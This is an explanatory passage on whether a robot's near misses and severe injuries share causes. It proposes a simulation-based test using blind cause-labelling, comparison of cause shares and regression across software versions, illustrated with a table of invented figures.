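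Near misses can also make learning easier, because software that learns only from crashes gets little feedback on whether it is becoming slightly safer. *Dynamically Expanding Capacity of Autonomous Driving with Near-Miss Focused Training Framework* (2024) designed its rewards to give the software a useful learning signal in both collisions and collision-free scenes. This benefit, too, doesn't depend on whether near misses and crashes come from the same errors.

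The reported gain also does not separate severe crashes from minor ones, and it is not evidence that the ratio of near misses to crashes is stable. If the software had 90% fewer crashes and just as many near misses, the ratio would have risen from 1,000 to 10,000 near misses per crash, so near misses can be excellent training data and still be a poor measure of risk.

### A test for one robot

A company could find out whether its robot's minor and severe failures share causes by combining simulation with the cause-coding methods researchers have used in human workplaces. It would need a simulator that includes people, several versions of the robot's software, and injury models that estimate how badly each contact would hurt someone.

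The company would first collect at least 1,000 minor and 1,000 severe incidents. Ordinary simulation would supply the minor ones, and a method such as multilevel splitting could supply the severe ones, each weighted by how likely it would be in normal operation. The simulator would have to include misunderstood instructions, unfamiliar clothing and failed limiters.

Two engineers would then separately label the cause of each incident without knowing how it ended. They would use the same list of specific causes and logs of what the robot had detected and what instruction it had received. To conceal the outcome, the company would cut every recording just before the contact or near miss, hide the injury estimate and mix the two groups at random. This would avoid the problem on British railways, where investigators examined injuries much more thoroughly than near misses.

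The company can also use simulation to check the labels. If an engineer blames late detection, the company can rerun the incident with the person detected on time. If the robot still hits the person, the label was wrong or incomplete.

The company would next compare each cause's share of minor incidents, pₖ, with its share of severe ones, qₖ. Since nearly all incidents are minor,

qₖ / pₖ ≈ cₖ / c

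where cₖ is the chance that an incident with cause k turns severe and c is the average over all causes. Equal shares therefore mean that every cause is equally likely to lead to severe harm. The table uses invented figures.

| Cause | Share of minor incidents | Share of severe incidents | Danger relative to average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late detection of a person | 80% | 40% | 0.5 |
| Bad grip | 17% | 20% | 1.2 |
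| Misunderstood instruction | 2% | 15% | 7.5 |
| Failed limiter | 1% | 25% | 25 |

Here D, which measures how much the two sets of shares differ, is 0.40, so a plain count of incidents would be a poor guide to severe harm. The company could instead weight each incident by the value in the last column. If a cause produced severe incidents but no minor ones, weighting would not help, and the company would have to test for that cause directly.

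The company should decide in advance the largest D it would accept, such as 0.1, and require the upper end of the confidence interval to be below that. Failing to find a significant difference, as in the British railway study, would not be enough.

The last step is to check whether minor and severe rates move together across software versions. For each version, the company would run the same set of situations, estimate the rate of minor incidents m and the rate of severe ones s, and fit

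log s = a + b log m

If severe harm falls in proportion to minor incidents, b is 1. If b is near 0, counting minor incidents is useless for comparing versions, and if b is negative, it is misleading. With 12 versions, the correlation would have to exceed about 0.58 to be statistically significant. The company would probably need more than 12, because successive versions are so alike.

The correlation could be strong even if one version had a much higher severe rate than its minor incidents would predict. To check for this, the company could calculate the ratio of severe to minor incidents from the first eight versions and use it to predict the severe rates of the other four. Some of those four should be versions that developers had retrained to reduce minor incidents, since the ratio is least likely to hold for them. If any prediction was less than half the simulated rate, the company should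 not rely on the count of minor incidents to approve updates.

The company can check part of the simulation against real robots, because real minor incidents are plentiful. It could label a few hundred from its warehouses in the same way and compare their causes with those of the simulated incidents. If 10% of the real incidents had a cause that never appeared in simulation, the company would have to add that cause to the simulation and repeat the test. It could not check the simulated severe incidents this way, so their rates would still depend on the injury models and on how realistically the simulated people behave.
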